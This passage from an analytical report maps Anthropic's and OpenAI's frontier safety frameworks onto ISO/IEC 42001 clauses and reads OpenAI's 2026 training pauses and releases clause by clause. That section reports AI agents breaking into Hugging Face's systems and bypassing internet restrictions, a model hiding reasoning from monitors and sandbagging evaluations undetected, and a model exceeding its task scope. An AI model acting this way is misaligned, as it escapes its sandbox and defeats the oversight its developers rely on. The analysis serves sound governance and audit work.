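| Published result | A certificate | None promised | A written commentary, unless the Trust asked for a private review |

Anthropic specifies that the procedural review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", a description that also fits an ISO audit. But the procedural reviewer and the certification auditor would notice different failures. If Anthropic published a Risk Report seven months after the last one, the procedural reviewer should record a breach of the six-month limit. A certification auditor could do so only if Anthropic had made the limit part of its management system. A missing impact assessment or an internal auditor who was not impartial would concern the certification body, but might never come up in the procedural review.

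Certification has the advantage of outside oversight, because accreditation bodies supervise certification bodies, which can suspend or withdraw a certificate. Anthropic's policy sets no qualifications for the procedural reviewer, does not promise to publish the findings and attaches no consequence to a bad result. But the reviewer starts from the promises that matter to people worried about catastrophic risk, and the certificate may not cover those promises at all. Anthropic could easily combine the two by writing the whole policy into its management system, asking the certification body to include it and using the procedural review as part of its internal audit.

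No combination of the two would establish whether a model is safe. To assess that, Anthropic relies on external review of its Risk Reports. It describes this review as an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it. Reviewers must know how evaluations for dangerous capabilities can mislead. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They comment on how strong the report's reasoning is, which claims they disagree with and whether Anthropic's redactions were justified. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

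Anthropic must arrange a review only if a report covers a highly capable model, meaning one past the threshold for automated R&D, and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not properly assess its conclusions. The redaction condition is sensible because outside experts can criticise a nearly complete report without an invitation. But they have no duty to do so, and they can't ask Anthropic follow-up questions as an appointed reviewer can. A heavily redacted report on a model that crossed only a weapons threshold would also not require a review unless the Trust requested one.

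The review can also finish after Anthropic has begun acting on a report's approval. Suppose the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report on 1 March and send it to the board and the Trust the next day. Anthropic has until 9 March to give it to the reviewers, and then asks for their commentary within 30 days, by 8 April. By then, Anthropic may have been acting on the approval for five weeks. It says it will try to work towards completing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report.

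Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has explicitly allowed it to divide a report among several reviewers, as long as at least one of them sees each part. A biology specialist can therefore leave the section on misalignment to someone better qualified. But an overall conclusion may depend on several sections, and no single reviewer has to have read them all. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to change its decision when a reviewer disagrees, so the review's influence depends on what the public, the board and the company's employees do with the published criticism.

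## Elements on each side that have no counterpart

The comparison has so far produced the following grades.

| Topic | Required | Accommodated |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | A criterion for telling acceptable from unacceptable risk (clause 6.1.1) | Capability thresholds as the form of that criterion, and the values in them; a numerical risk tolerance |
| Evaluations | Risk and impact assessments, repeated over time, with likelihood "where applicable" (clauses 6.1.2, 6.1.4, 8.2 and 8.4) | Threat models, capability tests and the developers' own timetables |
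| Safeguards | A treatment process, a statement of applicability, management's acceptance of residual risk and revision of treatments that fail (clauses 6.1.3 and 8.3) | Particular safeguards, efficacy thresholds and approval by a board or trust |
| Pause conditions | Criteria for training and release, planned changes to them and a response to breaches (clauses 8.1, 6.3 and 10.2) | The pause conditions themselves |
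| Reviews | Assigned responsibility, internal audit and management review (clauses 5.3, 9.2 and 9.3) | Special safety posts, board oversight, procedural reviews and external review |

Every entry in these five areas has a place in the standard, because clauses 4 to 10 leave so much to the organisation. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the standard "light on detail" in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*. Other elements of the frameworks are harder to place, and comparing them requires establishing how much an auditor could enforce under the nearest clause.

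### A fixed list of catastrophic risks

Anthropic must cover a fixed list of threat models in every Risk Report. Clause 6.1.2 doesn't name any risks, so an auditor couldn't object just because a developer's list differed from Anthropic's.

The nearest thing to a list of risks in ISO/IEC 42001 is in Annex C, which is informative and therefore not binding. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the annex suggests seven sources of risk, including complex environments, hardware faults, poor training data and immature technology. These are reasons a system might fail. Anthropic's list covers catastrophes and the abilities that could cause them. A model that helps someone build a weapon may be working perfectly, so a developer could go through all seven sources without considering that possibility.

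The list fits within the standard because a developer can write it into its risk assessment process. A fixed list makes it harder for a company to drop a risk when the results are inconvenient, but it may also encourage staff to ignore other risks. Clause 6.1.2 partly guards against this because its duty to identify risks extends beyond the developer's list, but it doesn't require a dedicated search for unknown risks.

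### Publication and disclosed redactions

Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports, and since July 2026 its policy has required it to disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version. It also aims to justify each redaction briefly, though it expects many justifications to be "very high-level". It may redact material for legal reasons or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, among other reasons.

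Clause 7.4 is the closest ISO/IEC 42001 comes to a duty to publish. It requires an organisation to determine what it will communicate about its AI management system, when, with whom and how. A developer could decide to keep its risk assessments internal and still meet this requirement. Under clause 6.1.4, an organisation can share the results of an impact assessment with interested parties of its choice "where appropriate". Control A.8.5 requires an organisation to determine and document its reporting obligations, but those obligations have to come from outside the standard, such as from a law or a contract.

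Clause 7.5.3 requires an organisation to protect its documents, including their confidentiality, but does not require it to tell readers what it has removed. A developer can adopt that rule itself, so the standard can accommodate both publication and disclosed redactions. An auditor with access to the full and redacted versions of a report could then compare them. If the developer had removed 40 passages and marked only 37, the three unmarked passages would be a nonconformity regardless of what they contained. Expert external reviewers would judge whether the developer had good reasons for removing the other 37.

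### Roadmaps with graded goals

Of these elements, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap has the closest match, in clause 6.2. That clause requires an organisation to set AI objectives, make them measurable if practicable, monitor them, communicate them and update them. When planning how to achieve them, the organisation must determine what it will do, what resources it needs, who is responsible, when it will finish and how it will evaluate the results.

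Clause 6.2 calls for a responsible person and a budget for each goal, which Anthropic's policy doesn't. But the clause doesn't require publication or specify an audience, so a developer could communicate its objectives in an internal memo. Anthropic shares its Roadmap with all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, publishes a redacted version and keeps past Roadmaps online.

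Publication matters most when a company is about to miss a goal. Anthropic says it will try not to make its goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. Under clause 6.2, an organisation updates its objectives "as appropriate". Suppose a developer plans to log all critical AI development by December, has reached 60% in November and lowers the target to 60%. It could then report in its year-end summary that it met the objective. If its roadmaps were published, anyone could compare them and see that the target had been lowered. If they weren't, an auditor would have to look for the earlier version.

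If the developer instead kept the target and missed it, the miss itself would probably not be a nonconformity under clause 6.2, because the clause requires objectives, plans and monitoring but not that the objectives be met.

### Recommendations for the whole industry

ISO/IEC 42001 has no clause that corresponds to Anthropic's recommendations to all frontier developers. Under clause 4.3, an organisation sets the scope of its own management system, and the requirements apply within that scope, so an auditor at Anthropic can't record a finding against another developer such as Google.

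Anthropic uses the recommendations to guide its own planning and policy work. It promotes them by setting an example, working on unsolved technical problems and lobbying directly and through industry groups. Ideally, it would like third parties to govern all relevant developers, deciding which of them must submit risk analyses and whether those analyses are adequate. It also wants countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, and to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. Certifying one company under ISO/IEC 42001 can't bring about such a system.

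Some of the related work fits the standard. For example, "by June, send policymakers three proposals for detecting outbreaks earlier" could be an objective under clause 6.2. A developer could also adopt one of the recommendations as its own risk criterion, but that commitment would be unilateral.

### Benefits that justify the risks

Anthropic's Risk Reports explain benefits and risks. The closest text in ISO/IEC 42001 is clause 6.1.1, which requires an organisation to determine its opportunities as well as its risks.

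ISO/IEC 42001 allows a developer to weigh risks against benefits to the world, as Anthropic does, but no clause requires any weighing of risks against benefits. A developer that chose to do it could count its own revenue as the benefit.

A developer can also use a model's benefits to argue for overriding a risk limit. In the invented example from the earlier sections, safeguards that block 95% of the added successes leave 0.00045 additional biological attacks a year, more than twice the limit of 0.0002. If each attack killed 5,000 people, the model would cause an average of 2.25 deaths a year. Suppose the developer estimates that the model would also save 100 lives a year through medical research. That estimate would seem to justify the release, but it would also seem to justify a release with no safeguards, which would cause an average of 45 deaths a year. The developer should instead compare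 the release with putting the same model behind stronger safeguards, which might keep most of the medical benefit.

A developer that both sets a limit and weighs benefits should state in its risk criteria which takes precedence. Otherwise, an auditor can't tell whether a release above the limit broke the developer's own rules.

### Requirements that the frameworks omit

The standard also contains requirements that a developer has little reason to cover in a framework for catastrophic risk. Anthropic's policy deals with harms such as existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and Anthropic says it is "not designed to be comprehensive". The following table compares the policy with six areas of the standard. A developer can meet these requirements in other documents, and Anthropic must do so for whatever its certificate covers.

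| Area | Text in ISO/IEC 42001 | What Anthropic's policy contains |
|---|---|---|
| Interested parties | Clause 4.2: determine the relevant parties, their requirements and which of these to address | Duties involving the board, the Trust, staff and external reviewers; no account of what users or other affected people require |
| Data quality | Controls A.7.2 to A.7.6: data management, acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation | A plan to search development logs for training data that conflicts with Claude's published constitution |
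| Competence | Clause 7.2: determine, ensure and document the competence of people whose work affects AI performance | Expertise requirements for external reviewers, but none for staff |
| Suppliers | Clause 8.1: control relevant external products and services; control A.10.3 adds a process for suppliers | A review of major contracts by the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Control of documents | Clause 7.5: identify, approve, protect and retain documents, and control changes | Version numbers, a change log and past Roadmaps; no retention period for test records |
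| Harms below the catastrophic level | Clause 6.1.4: assess consequences for individuals, groups and societies | A reference to the Usage Policy and to research on societal impacts |

Data quality is the only one of these areas without its own mandatory clause, so a developer could in principle exclude the data quality controls if it justified doing so. The other five areas apply to every certified organisation.

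**Interested parties.** ISO/IEC's definition of an interested party includes anyone who perceives themselves to be affected by a decision. Clause 4.1 also requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. An auditor could therefore record a nonconformity against a developer that had never considered climate change, even if it had tested its models thoroughly for weapons risks. Control A.8.4 calls for a documented plan to inform users about incidents, whereas Anthropic's policy states only that the company "may" give public notice of a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

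Evaluations need good data as much as training does, and Annex B's guidance on control A.7.4 covers both test and training data. If a 200-question test on dangerous biology had the wrong answer marked as correct for 30 questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score 170, or 85%. If the developer had set its warning level at 90%, the model would fall below it despite knowing everything on the test.

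Clause 7.2, on competence, covers anyone working under the organisation's control, which could include contractors who test safeguards. Anthropic has "internal subject matter experts" draft its Risk Reports but does not define the expertise they need. An auditor would want to see, for instance, how the company decided that the person assessing a threat from novel pathogens was qualified.

Under clause 8.1, a developer must control any supplier's service that is relevant to its AI management system, however little the service costs. A review that covers only major contracts, as Anthropic's does, could miss some of these services. For example, a developer might send an outside testing company a version of its model that almost never refuses a request, under a contract too small to count as major. The developer would still need to know who at the testing company can use the model and what happens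 to it afterwards.

**Control of documents.** Clause 7.5.3 also covers outside documents that an organisation needs for planning and operation. Anthropic's recommendations refer to a security level defined by RAND, so a developer using them as a criterion should record which edition of RAND's definitions it applies. ISO/IEC 42001 itself illustrates the need for such records, because two companies could cite different years and mean the same requirements. Its European adoption has a 2026 date in its reference number, although its title still refers to the 2023 text.

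**Lesser harms.** Annex B advises organisations assessing impacts to consider the specific protection needs of children, older people, people with impairments and workers. A chatbot that gave many teenagers harmful advice about dieting would not meet any of Anthropic's four thresholds, but its developer would still have to consider this harm under clause 6.1.4.

### How the frameworks score on established practice

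The frameworks might still be strong by measures of risk management other than ISO/IEC 42001. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They derived the criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to frontier AI.

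Researchers scored each of the 780 combinations of developer and criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment) and recorded their reasons. Commitments worded as "we may consider" scored lower than those worded as "we will". One researcher first scored three of the four dimensions, another first scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the overall score a developer would get if it matched the best performance on every criterion.

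| Dimension | Median | Best developer | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

They identify risk analysis and evaluation as the weakest area, though the median for risk identification was one point lower. Every developer scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance. None scored above 10% for looking for new kinds of risk, because the frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance. Measures against loss of control were also underdeveloped, and developers mostly described open research directions. In governance, seven of the twelve developers scored zero for internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, although Anthropic scored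 75%.

Certification would address only some of these weaknesses. It requires an internal audit programme, but a developer can be certified with a vague risk tolerance and no systematic search for new risks. ISO/IEC 42001 would therefore improve governance more reliably than it would improve risk analysis.

Stelling and colleagues caution that their criteria are an "aspirational benchmark" and don't describe current or achievable industry practice. They suggest that low scores may be natural in a young field, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean it does a third of what it reasonably could. The study covers only the published frameworks, so a company can score badly despite strong internal practices or score well while breaking its promises. The criteria also measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is.

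The rankings also call for caution because Campos and Papadatos helped write both the study and the framework behind its criteria. The study discloses that SaferAI, where its researchers worked, contributed to the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The assessment period closed before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2. The peer ceiling is probably more useful than the ranking, because it shows that other developers have already published many of the commitments that a typical framework lacks.

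### Where to put what doesn't match

A developer that wants to keep a commitment the standard doesn't require can write it into its AI management system as its own requirement, which auditors can check. But the company's lawyers may weaken the wording to avoid adverse findings, for instance by changing "we will publish within 30 days" to "we will aim to publish promptly". The public may also lose sight of the commitment, since companies rarely publish their internal procedures.

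If the commitment is a safeguard, the developer can add it as a control, but controls depend on the risk assessment. If a later assessment finds that the risk has disappeared, the developer can drop the control and record its reasons, even if the public understood the promise to be unconditional.

The remaining option is a separate public commitment. This lets the developer address outsiders in plain language and set ambitious goals, but a certification auditor has no reason to check the commitment. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. California's SB 53 may supply some of the missing enforcement. According to the same study, the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

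| Framework element | Best place for it | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of catastrophic risks | Own requirement under clause 6.1.2 | The freedom to drop a risk without a planned change |
| Publication and disclosed redactions | Own requirement under clause 7.4, with the rule itself also public | Some flexibility, because a late report becomes a nonconformity |
| Roadmap goals | Objectives under clause 6.2, also published | Possibly some ambition, if staff choose goals that are easy to measure |
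| Recommendations for the industry | Separate public commitment | Any check by a certification auditor |
| Explanation of benefits and risks | Own requirement under clause 6.1.2, with a rule of precedence in the risk criteria | The freedom to decide case by case whether benefits outweigh a breach of the limit |

Developers have less choice about the ISO/IEC 42001 requirements that their frameworks omit. For example, a public promise to hire competent people can't replace the evidence that clause 7.2 requires. For data quality and suppliers, developers can use the Annex A controls and add their own, such as a check for errors in evaluation questions or a limit on how long a testing company may keep a model. These controls take staff time, and some may slow testing.

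None of this has to go into the safety framework. The developer can keep it in other documents and refer to them in its AI policy, as clause 5.2 allows. Outsiders would then have no single document covering the developer's whole approach to risk. But if the developer put everything in the framework, readers would have to find the weapons thresholds among rules on data labelling and staff training.

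## OpenAI's pauses and releases of 2026 read clause by clause

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI twice paused the training of its most capable models, released its first model with Critical cyber capability and held back that model's successor. It published reasons for most of these decisions, so they make a good test of the mapping. For this exercise, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and related internal rules are treated as part of an AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI has not claimed this and probably had no certificate at the time, so any nonconformity found below is hypothetical.

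| Date in 2026 | Decision | Main clauses | Record an auditor would ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Halt research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | 10.2, 8.3 | Incident record, analysis of causes, search for similar cases |
| 7 August | Announce that Astra may have Critical cyber capability and pause some work on it | 8.2, 6.1.2 | Test results, expert judgements, wording of the threshold |
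| Announced 18 August | Pause some training for two weeks and hold the largest run | 8.1, 6.1.3 | Dated order with its reason and scope |
| 28 August | Restart the largest run | 8.1, 8.3 | Conditions for restarting and evidence for each |
| 1–3 September | Designate Astra as Critical and release it with limits | 6.1.3, control A.6.2.5 | Capabilities Report, Safeguards Report, dated approval |
| 20 September–1 October | Stop one run, pause the others, restart offline | 10.2, 8.3 | Alert log, time of the stop, revised safety case |
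| Autumn | Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | 6.1.3, control A.6.2.5 | Release criteria and the results that fell short |
| Described 18 November | Require a safety review before each stage | 8.1 | One review per model and stage |

### The July halt

In July, OpenAI established that agents running one of its cyber evaluations had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. The company soon restored a more restricted way of executing code, then decided workload by workload what could resume.

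Clause 10.2 would have required OpenAI to control the problem, deal with the consequences, and keep evidence of what it did and whether it worked. A halt was an obvious way to control the problem, but the clause lets the company decide how much to halt and for how long.

The requirement OpenAI had failed to meet is less obvious. OpenAI had written in its Frontier Governance Framework that model execution is sandboxed, with outgoing connections restricted by default. If the agents ran in a sandbox that proved too weak, the company had arguably followed its rule, and the fault lay in a risk treatment that didn't work. Clause 8.3 would then have required a new treatment.

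An auditor would probably have spent more time on monitoring. Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and did not monitor every run that used tools. After retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards it then used in its public products would have prevented the incident. The company therefore seems to have had suitable safeguards but not applied them to the evaluation. The auditor would have asked for the risk assessment that justified leaving them out.

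Clause 10.2 also requires a search for similar cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported on 16 September that OpenAI had disclosed six more incidents and was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. In November, California sued the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". An auditor could compare this allegation with OpenAI's own log, because clause 9.3 requires management to consider trends in nonconformities.

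The July decision was a response to an incident, and OpenAI's framework offered little guidance for it. At the High level, the framework calls for safeguards against misaligned cyber models in large-scale internal deployment, but an evaluation isn't clearly a deployment. Under the framework, evaluations are the way to discover danger, and below the Critical level there is no clear rule for an evaluation that itself causes harm.

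### The finding of 7 August

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of evaluations and on expert assessments. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident.

A large jump in a model's abilities is a significant change, so clause 8.2 would have required a new risk assessment, and clause 6.1.2 would have required comparing the results with the risk criteria. Neither clause specifies what a developer should do when that comparison is inconclusive.

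OpenAI's framework doesn't fully settle it either, because its duties begin when a model "reaches" a threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reported that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. On a strict reading, the duty to halt development did not yet apply. OpenAI has also written that it has, "out of an abundance of caution", treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, but that statement doesn't commit it to doing so again. An auditor would need a firmer rule, such as counting a model as Critical from the day the Safety Advisory Group cannot rule it out.

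OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. This may have been enough even on the cautious reading, since the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified suitable safeguards and security controls. The auditor would check that the specification came before the work that continued and that it met a Critical standard.

The file should also record who made the assessment. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Clause 5.3 requires clear responsibilities but not a team of that name, so a dated chart of who held which duty on 6 August, together with the names on the assessment, would answer the auditor's question whichever account is right.

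### The August pauses and the restart

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure environments. This was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

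Published accounts give different reasons for the pause. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown the urgency. Fortune also reported that the company had determined that Astra was a Critical risk, and that its framework committed it to pausing at that level. In its own announcement that day, OpenAI said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its infrastructure.

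OpenAI's announcements don't say when the pause began, which would help to establish why it happened. If it began before 7 August, the finding on Astra cannot have caused it. The pause's scope also suggests that the threshold was not the only reason, because the framework's halt applies to a Critical model and OpenAI paused its latest deployment models as a group. The incident and the finding probably both contributed. A certified developer would need an internal order stating when the pause began, which runs it covered and why, so that an auditor could check it against the developer's criteria under clause 8.1.

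That clause also requires control over planned changes, and a pause can do harm if it stops the wrong work. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first. This was sensible because the company needed results from that research before restarting the rest.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. It had said ten days earlier that it would first use smaller-scale training to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Clause 8.3 would have required evidence that the safeguards worked, beyond a list of what the company had installed. The clause would have left OpenAI to choose the tests and the pass mark, and the company published no pass mark.

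OpenAI restarted the run for future versions of Astra four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. An auditor would therefore ask which level the people who approved the restart had assumed. If they had assumed High, they might have applied a lower standard than the framework requires for developing a Critical model. OpenAI's public account suggests that they applied a stricter standard, but an auditor could confirm this only from the approval itself.

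### Designating and releasing Astra

The Critical designation of 1 September is the clearest case of a threshold driving a decision. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of how well a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the test material in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws and also relied on expert assessments. This is good practice under clause 6.1.2, which requires valid results, and would have been easy to defend in an audit.

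The designation meant that safeguards had to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm both during development and before release. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release, and released the model two days later. It initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders, to follow. Clause 6.1.3 would have required designated management to approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, and control A.6.2.5 covers the release requirements, but OpenAI still decided how much risk was acceptable.

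OpenAI published some of the evidence. In its tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving the rest to classifiers and monitoring. OpenAI's framework calls for an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but its announcement gives none. The auditor would look for the thresholds in the Safeguards Report and check that OpenAI had set them before seeing the results.

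On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards were sufficient and that it was still carrying out a new wave of red-teaming. By 3 September, it described new rounds of automated red-teaming as complete. The work may well have finished in time, but an auditor would want to know whether the person who accepted the risk had seen the results.

Monitoring was the weakest part of the case. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes evaded them in sabotage tasks too. OpenAI notes that these results come largely from tests with such instructions, and that Astra broke safety restrictions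 less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Clause 6.1.3 would have allowed management to accept the monitor's reduced reliability, but clause 8.3 would have required the company to verify that the treatment plan as a whole was still effective. OpenAI argues for auditing alignment in ways that don't depend on a model's written reasoning. A developer could include work on such methods in its treatment plan, with an owner and a date. OpenAI told the public about the problem, although no clause would have required it to.

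OpenAI also warned that the extra checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. The cyber threshold does not cover this disruption, but the impact assessment under clause 6.1.4 should.

### The September incident

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot questions. The safety case for the training had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second appears to have held, since The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports OpenAI's statement that a monitor had caught the incident.

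The response was slower than OpenAI intended. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

A month earlier, OpenAI had described a stricter rule for its highest-priority alerts. It expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that such an alert was false. The published accounts don't give the priority of the September alert. If it was highest-priority and the rule belonged to the management system, the delay was a nonconformity under clause 8.1, even though the agent did little damage. An auditor could reach this finding, the most definite in the exercise, from two timestamps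 and a written procedure, without judging how dangerous the model was.

OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Resuming required further red-teaming and confirmation that OpenAI had closed the gap. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model from the affected run, although the reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour. Clause 10.2 would have required a correction proportionate to the problem's effects, but not abandoning the model or stopping unrelated runs.

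The length of the halt is slightly uncertain. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports 11 days, and The Insider dates the restart, with the models offline, to 1 October. Counting back 11 days gives 20 September, the date of the incident itself, so the wider pause may have been shorter. An auditor would want separate start and end times for each workload.

An incident prompted this halt, as in July. The framework's rule on failing safeguards calls for a review but doesn't require the company to stop everything else in the meantime. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework fits this case better because it commits the company to recording foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. "The model reaches the live internet" would be such a condition. To make it effective, a developer would also have to specify what happens next and who can order it.

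### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model. ITPro attributes the decision to the agent's failure to stay within the scope of its tasks. OpenAI later confirmed that it had held the model back for safety reasons.

OpenAI had presented Astra as its most aligned model yet, partly because it stayed within its authorised scope. The next version fell short in this respect, so evidence of one model's alignment can't simply carry over to its successor. For this reason, Clause 8.2 would have required a new assessment of GPT-6.1 Astra.

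The Preparedness Framework's thresholds concern what a model is able to do, so none of them describes the tendency that OpenAI's tests had found in this model. The loss-of-control tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework are closer to covering it, but they also mostly describe abilities, and OpenAI calls them exploratory apart from the parts on self-improvement. The Preparedness Framework still gave OpenAI a reason to wait. If the new version was also Critical for cybersecurity, which seems likely, its safeguards had to include protection against misaligned actions, and a model that exceeds its instructions weakens that protection.

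Under control A.6.2.5, the auditor would compare the release criteria with the test results and could easily approve a decision not to release. OpenAI had also introduced an alignment evaluation for Astra and similar models that can block use by its own staff. The auditor would look more closely at this internal use, asking whether GPT-6.1 Astra had passed the evaluation and whether employees kept using a model the company considered unfit for customers.

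In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to publish its findings with each frontier model release. That promise doesn't cover a model it holds back, so outsiders may never see the evidence about that model. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require OpenAI to publish it either, because clause 7.4 lets the organisation decide what to communicate.

### Safety cases and stage reviews

By the end of September, OpenAI was turning its emergency measures into a regular procedure. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

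Six weeks later, the requirement was more definite. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research workload in which a model acts as an agent must now have a link to an approved safety case. The link is part of Control Room, the system behind the 35-second stop mentioned earlier. Each job gets its own number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If Control Room fails, it blocks all the jobs it covers.

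For an auditor, this is a great improvement on a written instruction. Clause 8.1 requires evidence that processes ran as planned, and Control Room should provide a list of every job with its approval. The auditor could compare that list with computing records to find jobs that bypassed the system. The list would show that a safety case existed, as one did for the September run, but specialists would have to judge whether the case's assumptions are sound.

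On 18 November, OpenAI described the wider procedure, in which a model needs one safety review before it moves from sandboxed research to use by employees and another before external release. Employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, so at that stage the company relies less on isolation and more on alignment, system-level protections and monitoring. The review before internal deployment therefore has to show that these can replace the barriers OpenAI is about to remove. After the September incident and the fall in Astra's monitorability, that review is probably the hardest to pass honestly.

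These reviews fit clause 8.1 better than anything in the 2025 framework, because each is a criterion attached to a process. The clause would require OpenAI to follow them once adopted, but OpenAI would decide their content and choose the reviewers. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under that wording, a review that never reached the group would conform, unless an internal rule specifies when the group must see one.

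OpenAI has since also arranged outside assessment. In November it named four organisations that would get access to its internal systems: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the existing safeguards would detect it. Clause 9.1 allows such work but does not require it, and the assessors can address technical questions that a certification auditor would have to leave open.

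### The rewritten framework

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework by the start of December 2026. In August, it said the new version would bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. In September, it was working on "a framework to codify" its safety-case practices, which could be the same document or a separate one.

The contents of the rewrite can only be inferred. The most likely additions are the measures OpenAI already uses: monitoring during training, safety cases for research runs and a review before each stage. These would impose duties at ordinary steps of development, so a model could fail a review without crossing a capability threshold, which would cover cases like GPT-6.1 Astra. The rewrite would also need to specify whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching a threshold and who may approve a restart.

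OpenAI has changed its practice but has not yet updated its published framework to match. An auditor would accept this if the new rules were in controlled internal documents, as clause 7.5 requires, and if the company had planned the change under clause 6.3. A blog post would not be enough, because staff need to know which version of a rule applies on a given day.

On 1 December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, suggested shared industry limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which may indicate where the company's thinking is going. Developers would have to prove at each limit that their safeguards are adequate. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. The criteria for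 passing the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

A single developer could adopt such a limit as a risk criterion under Clause 6.1.1, but an auditor would have trouble with the measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from its internal code, which outsiders can't verify. The emphasis on monitoring is more promising, since Astra was already harder to monitor than its predecessor when OpenAI released it. Such a rule would have required OpenAI to show that its monitoring was still good enough before going further.
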